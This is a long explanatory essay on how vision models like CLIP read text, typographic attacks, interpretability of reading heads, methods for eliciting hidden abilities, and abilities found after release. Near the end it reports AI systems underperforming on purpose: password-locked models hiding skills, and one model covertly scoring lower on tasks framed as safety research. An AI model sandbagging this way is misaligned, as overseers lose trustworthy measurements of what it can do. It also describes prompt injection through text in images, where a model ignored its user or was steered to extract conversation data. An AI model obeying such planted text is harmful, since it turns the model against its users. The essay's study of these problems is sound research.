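| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

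Random guessing between two answers would be right half the time. OpenAI's largest CLIP model chose the written word about twice as often as the object. CLIP model size made no noticeable difference, but OpenAI's models did significantly worse than the others at every size.

Training data did make a difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models of one design that other researchers had trained on different selections of web images. A model trained on an unfiltered pool got 88.7% of the labelled photographs right, while one trained only on images from that pool that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as well matched to their captions got 71.2%. This supports the suspicion that filtering data with CLIP, as LAION's compilers did, makes the next model more likely to share CLIP's attention to text. The result isn't conclusive, because Westerhoff and colleagues didn't measure how well the CLIP-type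 models read. The model trained on unfiltered data may have scored higher because it was worse at reading the handwritten notes, not because it was better at ignoring them.

Both LLaVA models use the vision encoder of OpenAI's largest CLIP, which scored 33.9% on its own. With the larger language model attached, the system got 84.9% right, so the encoder must still have been passing on enough information to identify the object, and the larger language model made better use of it. Larger language models also did better on reading tests, so in these systems reading and resistance to misleading labels improved together. But size doesn't guarantee resistance, since a 90-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama was fooled more often than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. When the researchers gave LLaVA an encoder that had resisted the labels better, the whole system didn't clearly become more robust,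 and its overall performance fell.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are now old models, but people still build systems around CLIP-type encoders. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) reports that misleading labels in a simulated home could lead a robot that relied on CLIP to pick up and deliver the wrong object.

### The parts of CLIP that carry words

Most CLIP models now use a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, each of which selects patches and passes on information from them. The transformer also has an extra position, called the class token, which gathers a summary of the whole image and becomes the embedding. A word on a sticky note can change CLIP's answer only if information about it reaches the class token from the patches showing the note.

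In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) followed that information through five CLIP models of different sizes. They printed a wrong category name on each of many ImageNet photographs, then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to name the object and one to name the printed word. The object probe's accuracy improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy was poor in the first half of the network, then rose sharply in the second half to over 99% at the end.

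This jump happens between the layers of a finished model, so it doesn't show whether reading appears abruptly during training. It also doesn't show how CLIP represents a word, because the probe only had to distinguish 100 printed names and could have used either their letters or their overall shapes.

To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention went from the class token to patches containing text, and a few heads stood out. Starting with the head that had the highest share, they worked down the list and switched off each head's contribution to the class token if that helped CLIP ignore the printed words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs dropped by one percentage point. They switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model, and between 4.5% and 10.1% of heads across all five models. Accuracy on the photographs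 with wrong names rose by 17 to 22 percentage points.

They also increased and decreased how much the same heads attended to the image patches. The printed word influenced CLIP's answer more when attention increased and less when it decreased. This is better evidence than the ranking alone that the heads transmit the words.

The models became worse at reading, with accuracy falling by 9 to 30 points on IIIT5K, the collection of cropped words that OpenAI had used. But the largest model still chose the right word from a short list 54% of the time, down from 75%. Some information about words must therefore reach the embedding by other routes.

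Hufe and colleagues also tried a much simpler defence, which was to run ordinary text-detection software on each image and blur whatever it found. This worked better than switching off heads in all five models and had almost no effect on photographs without added words. But the detector has to run on every image, whereas switching off the heads is a single change to the model. In a model that classifies skin lesions, printed words had lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and switching off heads recovered up to 19 points.

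In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied what such heads encode by breaking down each head's output into many simpler features and collecting the images that activated each feature most. In some heads the images shared a subject, such as mallards or film cameras, while in others they shared only lettering. One feature in a text-focused head responded to pictures containing the words "Tamron" and "Tabor", which look alike but have unrelated meanings.

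That feature is some of the most direct evidence that part of CLIP's reading depends on the look of words. The researchers describe the features in these heads as tuned to the shapes of text. But "Tamron" and "Tabor" also share several letters in nearly the same order, so a system that worked from letters might group them too. Although the example counts against the idea that these heads carry meaning, it doesn't show whether they respond to letters or word shapes.

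Their defence also reduces the accuracy lost on ordinary photographs from switching heads off. Suppressing the chosen heads on every image raised average accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs of labelled objects from 45.6% to 82.4%, but lowered it by one percentage point on ordinary photographs. When the researchers suppressed a head only if its output was unusually strong, accuracy was 76.8% on the labelled objects and fell by 0.2 points on ordinary photographs.

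The same approach has helped vision-language models much less. In an earlier paper, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues switched off text-focused heads in the vision encoders of seven recent models and asked questions about images with misleading text. The gains ranged from nothing to 1.7 points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, went from 70.1% to 71.7%. The researchers describe these gains as substantial, but they are small. Many of these models have no class token and use information from every patch, so the words can't be blocked at a single place. The researchers had to use the top-left patch in place of a class token to choose which heads to switch off, and they may have missed some that matter.

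### Reading as copying

Vision-language models can write out the text they see, so what counts as reading for them depends partly on their language models. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the layer where text from an image starts to affect the answer. They painted the text out of 315 images, recorded how the language model's internal activity changed, and worked out the main directions of that change. They then removed these directions at one layer after another to see where reading suffered most.

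In Qwen3-VL-4B, the most sensitive point was halfway through the network, where removal cut reading accuracy on everyday scenes by 70 points. In Phi-4 and InternVL3.5, it was in the early layers. Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference to design, since Qwen3-VL feeds visual information into several layers of the language model while the other two supply it all at the start. The pattern isn't very stable, though. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the most sensitive point moved to 83% of the way through the network for one set of test images and to 11% for another. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, it was near the very end on all three sets.

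A single direction accounted for 73% of the change at one layer. Steinberg and Gal take this as a sign that the text signal is simple. But the direction seems more likely to register mostly that the image contains text, since one number can hardly distinguish thousands of words. Removing it could stop a model from reading without revealing how the model tells one word from another.

Removing the text directions sometimes improved other abilities. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy at counting objects rose from 91.4% to 95.7%, and to 98.3% in the best of about a dozen variants. Steinberg and Gal suggest that reading competes with other visual processing. The best of a dozen results tends to overstate the effect, but most of the variants improved Qwen3-VL-4B's counting, so the effect in that model is probably real. The same kind of change made InternVL3.5 much worse at everything Steinberg and Gal tested.

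Language models contain retrieval heads, which find a relevant passage earlier in a typed text and help to copy it into the answer. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models use the same heads to transcribe text from an image. They ranked all 336 heads in Qwen2-VL-2B's language model twice, once by how often each head focused on the part of the image showing the word the model was about to write, and once by how well it picked out a fact hidden in a long typed document with no image.

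The top-20 lists of retrieval heads and reading heads shared 13 heads for running text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas, compared with about one expected by chance. When the researchers switched off the top retrieval heads, the error in transcribed text, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.11 to 0.62. Switching off the top reading heads reduced the model's success at finding facts in typed documents from 91% to between 25% and 40%. Heads on both lists mattered no more than randomly chosen ones when the model only had to name the objects in a picture, so they aren't important for every task.

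The researchers then made pairs of images that differed in one character. They took the information these heads had drawn from that character's position in one image and transferred it to the other. This shifted the model towards the transferred character, while transfers from elsewhere in the image had no effect. The shift was never large enough to change what the model wrote, so other parts of the model must also carry the character's identity.

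On this account, a vision-language model transcribes a page by repeatedly finding the next piece of text and copying it. It wouldn't need to understand a word to write it down. But Steinberg and Gal cite a 2025 study by Ingeol Baek and colleagues, which found that the heads used for reading images were distinct from ordinary retrieval heads. Baek's team used questions with short answers, while Huangfu and colleagues used full transcription, which may explain some of the disagreement.

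Reading heads may do more than either account suggests. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reports that, in four vision-language models, the heads responsible for reading could also be used to describe the content of image regions that contain no text. Interfering with the information these heads draw on changed how the models described images. Switching off such heads to stop a model from reading could therefore also affect its descriptions.

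Huangfu and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models on 12,000 examples of transcription, to see what changes when a general model becomes a specialist reader, and ranked the heads again. For each kind of content, between 17 and 20 of the top 20 heads stayed the same, although their relative importance changed. Specialist training seems to have adjusted a mechanism that the general models already had. But 12,000 examples might have been too few to build a new mechanism, even if a better one exists.

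Comparing a general model with models built for documents helps address that objection. Bouwens, in *Low-Dimensional Document Structure Subspaces in Specialized vs. Emergent OCR Models*, showed 300 scanned documents to two specialist models, GLM-OCR and PaddleOCR-VL, and a general model, Qwen3.5-2B. On a measure of how separately a model represents different aspects of document structure, the specialists scored 0.715 and 0.774 and the general model scored 0.704. The similarity between the models' internal representations was above 0.90 for every pair, and the specialists resembled the general model slightly more than they resembled each other. A tester looking inside these three models would have had trouble telling which one was not built for reading, though models that represent documents similarly can still differ in how accurately they read them.

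## How testers bring out an ability nobody designed

Getting a model to show an ability it has is called elicitation. The simplest method is to look at what the model does. Methods that take more work add parts to the model, change its internal activity or train it further. Reading is a good case for comparing these methods because researchers now know that CLIP could read a little in 2021. They can ask which methods would have revealed this to a tester who didn't expect it.

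### Looking at outputs

CLIP's developers first noticed that the model could read by observing its behaviour. They also noticed this way that it could often recognise where a photograph was taken, and then built a test of that ability from photographs taken in 211 countries. Observing a model takes almost no effort, and the tester doesn't have to decide beforehand which ability to look for.

Discovering an ability like this depends on luck. Somebody had to give CLIP pictures with writing in them, along with captions for which the writing made a visible difference, and then understand what the scores meant. A team that tested only pictures without writing, such as terriers and beaches, would not have noticed that CLIP could read. Looking at the output of Web-DINO, the image-only encoder, would not have worked either, because it is a list of numbers that a person can't interpret.

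Trying a model out casually also gives a poor idea of how well it can do something. CLIP's developers had to run their five tests to learn that the model read cropped words fairly well and house numbers badly.

### Running existing benchmarks

A tester who ran only the standard tests of 2020 would have missed CLIP's ability to read. Simon Kornblith and colleagues had compared vision encoders on 12 image data sets in 2019, and CLIP's developers began with the same 12 to avoid choosing tests that favoured their model. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* notes that none of the 12 measures reading or the recognition of places, facial expressions or actions. On these tests the best CLIP model beat the best earlier model by an average of 2.6 points, which makes it look only slightly better at recognising objects.

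The team then added 15 data sets, and the lead grew to 5 points. Some of CLIP's largest gains over the best ImageNet model came on the two tests that require reading words. A tester who sees such an outlier could notice an ability that nobody expected, but only if the collection includes the right test.

In this case the developers already knew about the ability that the benchmarks measured. They made one of the two reading tests themselves, by turning film-review sentences into images, and they admit that the whole collection of benchmarks is "co-adapted with the development and capabilities of CLIP".

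### Changing the question

Testers can get better results from CLIP by typing better captions. A category name alone works poorly, partly because web captions are seldom a single word and partly because some names are ambiguous. "Boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete, so the developers wrote "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet". For the reading tests, putting quotation marks around the word or number improved the results.

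Across 36 data sets, wording the prompts better and averaging the results over several wordings raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by almost 5 points, about as much as quadrupling the computing power. A tester who words prompts carefully for one model and carelessly for another could easily mistake the difference in effort for a difference in ability.

CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a paper label that said "iPod". In the Alignment Newsletter in 2021, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, warned against describing this as CLIP thinking that it was looking at an iPod. The testers had asked CLIP to complete a caption with a single ImageNet category, so it could choose "Granny Smith" or "iPod", but not an apple with a piece of paper saying "iPod". Shah suggested that CLIP might "know" the full answer and have no way to give it.

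Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research discussion site, that this had already been solved. Branwen linked to demonstrations in which better captions made the labels much less misleading. Shah accepted the point and drafted a correction saying that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it.

The exchange shows that a forced choice can make a model look more confused than it is, but "know" still seems too strong a word for this evidence. A caption that mentions both an apple and the word "iPod" matches two things in the picture, so CLIP could choose it even if it detected only which things were present. A stricter test would also offer the reverse caption, an iPod with a piece of paper saying "apple". If CLIP reliably preferred the right caption, that would be evidence that it distinguishes the object from the writing.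 The captions' wording probably isn't the whole explanation for the confusion, since Chelsea Voss had also found it with linear probes, which don't use captions.

A tester can change the picture as well as the question. Shah's newsletter also summarises an experiment by Stanislav Fort, who took small photographs from ten categories and added a handwritten sticker naming the right category to each one. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Anyone with an ordinary test of object recognition could do this and discover that CLIP responds to writing. But CLIP had only ten words to tell apart, so the result is little evidence of how well it reads. A tester would also need some reason to try stickers.

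### Probing the embeddings

A linear probe doesn't depend on finding good captions. The main CLIP paper gives zero-shot and probe scores for several versions of the model on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on film-review sentences turned into images (SST-2).

| Model | Digits, zero-shot | Digits, probe | Sentences, zero-shot | Sentences, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, mid-sized (ViT-B/16) | 56.0% | 99.0% | 59.8% | 75.5% |
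| CLIP, large (ViT-L/14) | 87.2% | 99.2% | 64.0% | 80.8% |
| CLIP, large, with sharper images | 88.4% | 99.2% | 67.9% | 80.5% |
| Best of 56 other models | – | 98.9% | – | 59.0% |

The probes showed almost no difference between the large and mid-sized models in recognising digits, as both models' output contained nearly all the information needed. The large model scored far higher on the zero-shot test because the ten typed captions were much worse at extracting that information from the smaller model's output.

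Guessing would score about 50% on the sentences. A tester who saw the mid-sized model score 59.8% might reasonably have concluded that it could barely read. But the probe scored 75.5%, well above all the other encoders.

The gap also appears in tasks other than reading. On most of CLIP's tests, zero-shot accuracy was 10% to 25% below the probe's, and it came within three points on only five. Some of the gap may be unrelated to captions, however. For these versions of CLIP, the team trained the probes on numbers taken just before the final step that produces the embedding, and that step may discard useful information.

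The probes were also trained on labelled examples, 60,000 digits and 7,792 sentences, while the zero-shot tests used none. The sentence labels almost certainly didn't teach the probe to read, because the large model's probe had only about a thousand weights to adjust, and probes trained on the same labels scored no higher than 59.0% with any other encoder.

Probing would have confirmed CLIP's reading more clearly than any caption. But a probe can only find what its labels cover, so somebody would still have had to think of testing for reading. Probing also requires access to the encoder's output, which people outside a company often don't have. Even when a probe finds information in that output, people may not be able to use it through captions. A person who sorts handwritten digits by typing captions still gets 88% right, however well a probe does.

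### Attaching a language model

A probe could show that an image-only encoder distinguishes printed words, but testers have to connect the encoder to a language model to get written answers, as Fan and colleagues did with Web-DINO.

When testers connect a vision encoder to a language model, the score reflects both. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Han, Tong and colleagues connected a vision encoder to language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters. Scores on text and charts depended strongly on the size of the language model. An encoder could therefore score poorly on reading because the language model was too small.

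The method also takes a lot of training. Han and colleagues used a million captioned images to train the connection, then 3.5 million questions and instructions, about 2 million of them with images. A tester who does that much work probably already suspects that the ability exists. With so much training, the system may also have learned to read during the test.

### Changing a model's internal activity

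Some abilities appear only when researchers interfere with the model's internal workings. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) reports examples in small image generators. (A different Park and colleagues followed CLIP's reading through training.) The researchers trained the generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, but never small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle on request, a generator would have to separate size from colour and combine them in a new way.

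The researchers saved copies of the generators during training, asked each copy for a small blue circle and used a classifier to check the picture. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did.

They then tried two other methods. In one, they strengthened the part of the model's internal activity that corresponds to "blue". In the other, they only exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). From about 6,000 steps, both methods worked in all five runs. For at least the next 2,000 steps, a tester using ordinary prompts would have wrongly reported that the generators couldn't combine the two properties.

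The researchers' push towards blue wasn't enough by itself to produce small blue circles, since the same push failed on copies of the model saved earlier. In another check, they took the component that processes prompts from a fully trained generator and put it into earlier copies. Those copies began to draw small blue circles at about the same point in training as with the other two methods. After that point, the generators seem to have learned mainly how to connect the prompt to an ability they already had.

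Photographs of celebrities gave a similar result. The training photographs included no women wearing hats, and after 2 million steps ordinary prompts still tended to produce women without them. Interventions began to produce the hats at around 500,000 steps. The researchers acknowledge that their main evidence comes from very simple artificial pictures, and it isn't clear how often large generators have such hidden abilities.

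The result suggests another explanation for why CLIP began to read late in training. The test that showed this late start matched pictures of words with typed captions, so the vision encoder might have distinguished the words earlier, before its embeddings lined up with the text encoder's. Linear probes on saved copies of the model would help test this.

This method would have been little use for discovering that image models could read, though. The researchers knew which part of the internal activity stood for "blue" because they had set up the experiment around colour and size. A tester who had never thought of reading would not have known which part to strengthen.

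### Automating the search

All the methods so far rely on a person having a suitable idea, or at least a suitable picture. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used a language model to come up with the ideas instead. This model, called the scientist, invents tasks for a second language model, called the subject, which can be a copy of the first.

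The process starts with trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!". In each round the scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a short computer program, with instructions for the subject and a way to score the answer. It tries the task on the subject and adjusts the difficulty. The software then looks up the most similar earlier tasks, and the scientist discards the new one if it isn't different enough to be interesting. The subject attempts each surviving task several times. Consistent successes go into the archive as abilities, and consistent failures as weaknesses.

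With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers couldn't find online, but failed to do three arithmetic operations in sequence. About a fifth of the proposed tasks were still new at the end, so there were more to find.

The results depended heavily on which model served as the scientist. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 in that role, the process produced 2,873 new tasks for the same subject, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echo. Neither list can therefore be close to complete. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientist models together.

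Human reviewers found 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with human judgement, but they were slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks. One of the paper's examples of success looks doubtful. The task describes a solid object from three sides, but the front view makes it 7 units tall and the side view makes it 5. GPT-4o answered that it was a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5, and the paper presents this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. Unexpected abilities are hard to score because there is no established test to check the scores against.

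The 2025 system would have missed CLIP's ability to read, because it handles only text. A version that could make images might well have found it, since printing a word on a picture is an obvious test and a program can easily check CLIP's similarity scores. This kind of system is less likely to help find abilities that nobody has written about, because the scientist model draws on human writing.

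### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Further training can bring out more than any prompt, but the result is harder to interpret. If a model reads well after practising on a million labelled pages, it may already have been able to read, or it may have learned from those pages. CLIP's developers used linear probes for their main comparisons partly for this reason. They warned that retraining the whole encoder for each test could hide what the original training had failed to teach.

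Language models that have learned only from text can answer questions about pictures after fairly little training with images. Researchers often say that this training "unlocks" visual knowledge the models already had from text. To see how much such models had, Han and colleagues trained their own on different amounts of text, from none to 100 billion tokens, and then gave them all the same training with images.

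The models with no text training are the control, because anything they can do must come from the later stages. Scores generally rose with the amount of training text, so the text helped, but its contribution to reading was less clear. When the researchers removed the perception examples from the image training, scores on text and charts were among those that fell most. Removing the reasoning examples had only a small effect on them. Han and colleagues conclude that reasoning about pictures comes mainly from text, while perception depends more on the vision encoder and the training with images.

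The comparison isn't quite even, because the collection contained about 1.8 million perception examples and 0.6 million reasoning examples, so removing the perception examples takes away three times as much practice. Even so, the result is a reason not to credit all of a combined system's reading ability to its original training.

Another experiment shows that a higher score can be misleading. Han and colleagues gave two models an extra round of training on questions about pictures, but left out the pictures. The models' overall scores on visual tests rose by about 0.9 points, presumably because they had become better at handling the question format and guessing from the wording. But their scores on text and charts fell by 0.7 and 1.0 points, perhaps because it is hard to guess what a sign says without seeing it.

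One common way to tell whether a model already had an ability or gained it from further training is to look at how little training it needed. If a handful of examples is enough for a task that normally takes thousands, the model probably had most of the ability already. CLIP does well by this standard, since its zero-shot accuracy, with no examples, was on average about the same as that of a linear probe trained on four labelled images per category.

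But "little" has no agreed meaning, and it depends on the task. Facebook's engineers taught Rosetta to find text in images using roughly half a million images. A tuning set of a few million examples is small beside the billions of images used to train an encoder, but if it includes plenty of reading exercises, it could teach a model a good deal about reading.

A control is better evidence than the amount of data. If the tester gives the same further training to a model that lacks the original training, the difference between the two scores shows what the original training contributed. The controls were the 56 other models for CLIP's probes and the ImageNet encoders for Web-DINO. Testing on words that were missing from the further training also helps, because a system that has only memorised the practice words should fail on new ones. Materzyńska and colleagues did this with nonsense strings.

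Freezing most of the model further narrows down where an ability came from, because training can't change the frozen part. But a good result is evidence that the ability was already there only if the part being trained is too simple to learn the task alone. That is clearly true of a linear probe, but not of a language model with 8 billion parameters.

### What a failed test shows

Suppose a tester tries several methods on a model and reports the best score. The model's real limit is the best score any method could get, including methods nobody has tried. Trying another method can raise the reported score but never lower it, so a low score sets only a lower bound on what the model can do.

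Even as a lower bound, the best score from many wordings can be too high. If 80 wordings of a yes-or-no question were all no better than guessing, and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 54% on a 1,000-question test by luck alone. Testers can avoid this by choosing the wording on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. CLIP's developers admit that they repeatedly checked their results on full validation sets, often with thousands of examples, while developing the model, which is unrealistic for a test that is supposed to involve no examples.

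A failure to bring out an ability is more informative when several different methods all fail. Before about 6,000 training steps, none of the methods that Park, Okawa and colleagues tried could get the model to produce a small blue circle. Then more than one began to work at about the same time. This is fairly good evidence that the model lacked the ability at first. The evidence would be much weaker if only ordinary prompts had failed.

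Testers can also check a method by trying it on a model known to have a hidden ability. For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained language models to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password, then tested whether elicitation methods could bring it out without the password. If a method fails this test, there is little reassurance in its finding nothing in an ordinary model. Even a method that passes may still miss abilities that are hidden for other reasons, since a deliberately hidden skill may be easier or harder to recover than one like CLIP's reading.

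All this assumes that the model tries equally hard however the task is framed. But OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

### What evaluators advise

Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities worry most about underestimating them, because failing to notice that a model can break into computer networks could do far more harm than failing to notice that it can read shop signs. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* therefore calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, with carefully written prompts and outside tools where these help.

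Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, researchers at the institute, explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that multiple-choice questions, the kind of test CLIP can take, are popular because a computer can mark them easily. They add that testers can learn much more about a model in other ways. If a model can write, asking it to transcribe a sign would reveal more about its reading than asking it to pick the right word from a list.

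METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an example protocol for testing whether a model could act autonomously in dangerous ways. METR suggests that its guidelines on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's abilities, could be useful for any test that depends on those abilities. The accompanying *autonomy evals guide* includes advice on allowing for abilities that testers failed to bring out, and a list of checks on whether the results are meaningful.

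The guide also warns that testers can make the opposite mistake and overestimate a model by wrongly dismissing its failures as spurious, meaning caused by the test and not by a lack of ability. Whether a failure is spurious can depend on the tester's purpose. CLIP's errors on handwritten digits were largely spurious for a tester studying what its encoder had learned, but real for anyone who planned to sort handwritten forms by typing captions.

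## Abilities found only after release

Developers have limited time to test a model before they release it. Afterward, many more people try it with their own pictures and questions, and some find abilities the developer never announced. In the cases below, this took from a few days to more than two years, except for one ability that was found before release and is a useful comparison.

### What OpenAI published about CLIP, and when

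OpenAI knew that CLIP could read when it announced the model in January 2021. On 4 March, it published the typographic attacks, in which a written label makes CLIP misidentify an object. OpenAI may have found the problem in less than the two months it took to publish it. Three anonymous reviewers read Goh and colleagues' article for Distill, so the team must have discovered the effect some time before March, perhaps even before the announcement.

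At that point OpenAI was "still determining if and how" it would release large versions of CLIP. It released two more versions along with the article and hoped that other people's experiments would inform its decision. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, dated January 2021, also warned that the company had not developed the model for general deployment. Anyone who wanted to deploy such a model would first have to study its abilities in the setting where they planned to use it, which left much of the search for those abilities to outsiders.

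### The red circle

In April 2023, Oxford researchers Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi showed in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* that if someone draws a red circle on a picture, CLIP matches captions mainly to whatever is inside the circle, while still taking some account of the rest of the picture.

One of their tests used photographs of birds, with a list of body parts and a list of positions. The researchers circled each position on a separate copy of the photograph, and CLIP compared every copy with the typed name of every part. A matching procedure then assigned each name to one position and got 58.2% right. Cropping the photograph around each position instead, which is the usual way to direct a model's attention, got 25.5% right, and guessing would get 8.2%.

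Other marks worked less well than red circles. Without the final matching step, circles of various sizes and colours averaged 33.5%, arrows 28.3%, squares 24.1% and crosses 21.5%. Red circles averaged 36.4%, and circles in four other colours averaged between 32.4% and 34.3%. Changing a circle's size could affect the score more than these differences between colours, so the evidence that CLIP responds best to circles is stronger than the evidence that it responds best to red.

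Shtedritski and colleagues think CLIP learned this from pictures that people had marked by hand. They couldn't search all of its training data, but they had YFCC15M, a public collection that formed part of it. They trained a classifier to look for marked pictures and ran it on 6 million images. When they checked the 10,000 most likely ones by eye, they found 70 marked pictures.

That is about one image in 86,000. At the same rate, CLIP's 400 million training images would include about 4,700 marked ones. The true number could be higher, because the classifier may have missed some and news sites, which often circle suspects and missing people, may be more common in the rest of the data. Marked images would still be far rarer than the evidence for reading, since Lin and colleagues found captions that repeat a printed word in a third of LAION-2B. Someone who browsed CLIP's training data for an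 afternoon would have seen many such captions but probably no red circles.

A test in which the model had to find what a phrase described gives some indirect support for this explanation. When the phrase described a person, circles beat a cropping method by 15 percentage points (58.6% to 43.5%), but for everything else they were only one point ahead. A second set of phrases gave a similar pattern. This pattern would be expected if the circles in the training data were mostly around people, although cropping might also work worse on people for some other reason.

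The circles also made CLIP more likely to label faces as criminal. The researchers had CLIP choose among positive, neutral and criminal labels for computer-generated faces. One of the largest versions chose a criminal label for 63.9% of the faces without circles and 80.9% with them. For photographs of real people, the share rose from 29.8% to 47.9%. Agarwal and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that CLIP attached such labels to faces, so only the effect of the circles was new.

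At least the best version of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained and tested by early 2021, already had the ability. A small version placed only 19.1% of the bird parts correctly, so someone experimenting with it might have seen little of interest. OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14-336* (2022), the version with the highest red-circle scores, was available by 22 April 2022, according to its download page. The discovery came 27 months after CLIP's announcement, but only about a year after outsiders could easily download the version that shows the ability best.

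### Instructions written in pictures

Users of GPT-4 found within days that it could follow instructions written inside a picture. OpenAI published the *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023), a safety document about the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 25 September 2023, as it was making that version widely available. On 4 October a user posted an example in which text in a picture told the model to ignore the user's request, and the model did so. DailyAI also describes a more serious demonstration by the security specialist Johann Rehberger, in which the text in the picture was meant to extract information from the conversation. By 14 October the software developer Simon Willison had published a summary of such attacks, and he considered images a whole new way to carry them out (Willison, 2023).

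Nobody was surprised that GPT-4 could read, and OpenAI had already tested it with pictures of written instructions. The company, quoted in The Stack, explained that it took known written tricks for getting round the model's rules and turned them into screenshots. The user was the attacker in those tests, but could be the victim in the October example, having innocently uploaded a picture that somebody else had written on.

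OpenAI therefore knew about the ability and about one of its dangers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it had thought of the other danger. The attacks on CLIP were at least a hint, because there too writing in a picture influenced the model more than its users wanted.

### A video generator that solves mazes

Veo 3 is a Google model that makes short videos from a written request, with or without a starting picture. Google announced it in May 2025 and opened it to developers on 17 July (Fortin, Martins and Odoom, *Build with Veo 3, now available in the Gemini API*, 2025). That September, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) that it could do dozens of visual tasks besides making attractive videos. They ran their experiments through the same public service that Google's customers use.

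The researchers had to express each task as a video. To find the edges of objects in a photograph, they asked for a video in which the edges turn into black outlines and everything else fades away. For mazes, they asked for a video of a red circle sliding along the white path and stopping on a green one, and a program checked that the red circle hadn't gone through a wall.

The researchers ran the model on each of 62 tasks twelve times and judged the results themselves. They took a single success as a sign that the model had the ability, and frequent success as a sign that it could do the task reliably. This standard is generous, but it suits a search for unknown abilities, where even a rare success is worth following up.

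Researchers measured seven other tasks more carefully. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes (five squares by five) within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, Veo 3 would succeed on about 14% of single attempts and Veo 2 on about 1.5%. The real rates would be higher if some mazes were much easier than others. Even so, someone who gave Veo 3 one maze and watched one video could easily have concluded that it couldn't solve mazes.

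The wording of the request mattered even more in a task where the model had to complete a symmetrical pattern. The best and worst wordings differed by 40 percentage points on recognisable shapes and 64 points on random patterns. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do. Veo 3 still failed at some tasks, such as planning how to get a sofa through a small door, and did worse than guessing on puzzles about rotated or reflected shapes.

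Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each request before the video model receives it. Some of the solutions, including those to Sudoku puzzles, probably came from the language model. The researchers checked three of the main tasks, including the mazes, by giving the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a capable language model, which couldn't solve them reliably. The video model was therefore probably mostly responsible for the solutions to those tasks, but the source of many other abilities remains uncertain.

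According to BGR's *Google Flow Has New AI Features To Improve Your Filmmaking Process*, some Veo users discovered after the launch that they could draw or write instructions on the starting picture and the model would follow them. Google added this to Flow, its filmmaking tool, on 21 October 2025 as "Doodle on your images". Google's *4 ways to refine your content in Flow* recommends it as an alternative to working out the perfect written prompt. Much the same behaviour in GPT-4 had been a security problem two years earlier.

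### A sugar loaf from 1758

Mark Humphries, a historian who tests language models on old handwriting, came across Google's Gemini 3 about a month before its launch. In October 2025, Google's AI Studio website occasionally showed users two answers to a question so they could pick the better one, and people suspected that one came from an unreleased model. Humphries resubmitted each document, sometimes more than 30 times, until a second answer appeared. He tested five difficult documents this way and reports in Generative History's *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?* that the new model got 1.7% of the characters wrong.

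Humphries then uploaded a page from the accounts of a merchant in Albany, New York, more or less to see what would happen. One line recorded the sale of a loaf of sugar, followed by the digits 145, a price of 1 shilling and 4 pence, and a total of 19 shillings and 1 penny. Humphries had asked for an exact copy, but the model wrote "14 lb 5 oz" instead of 145. The arithmetic supports this reading, since 14 pounds and 5 ounces at 16 pence a pound comes to 229 pence, or 19 shillings and 1 penny.

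Humphries took the inserted units as a sign that the model had reasoned out the answer without being asked. One of his readers suggested a simpler explanation, that the clerk had left a slightly wider gap after the 4. A model that read "14 5", and had learned from other ledgers that merchants sold sugar by weight, could have supplied the units without calculating anything. Humphries tried hundreds of times to repeat the result, but he never got the unreleased model for that page again.

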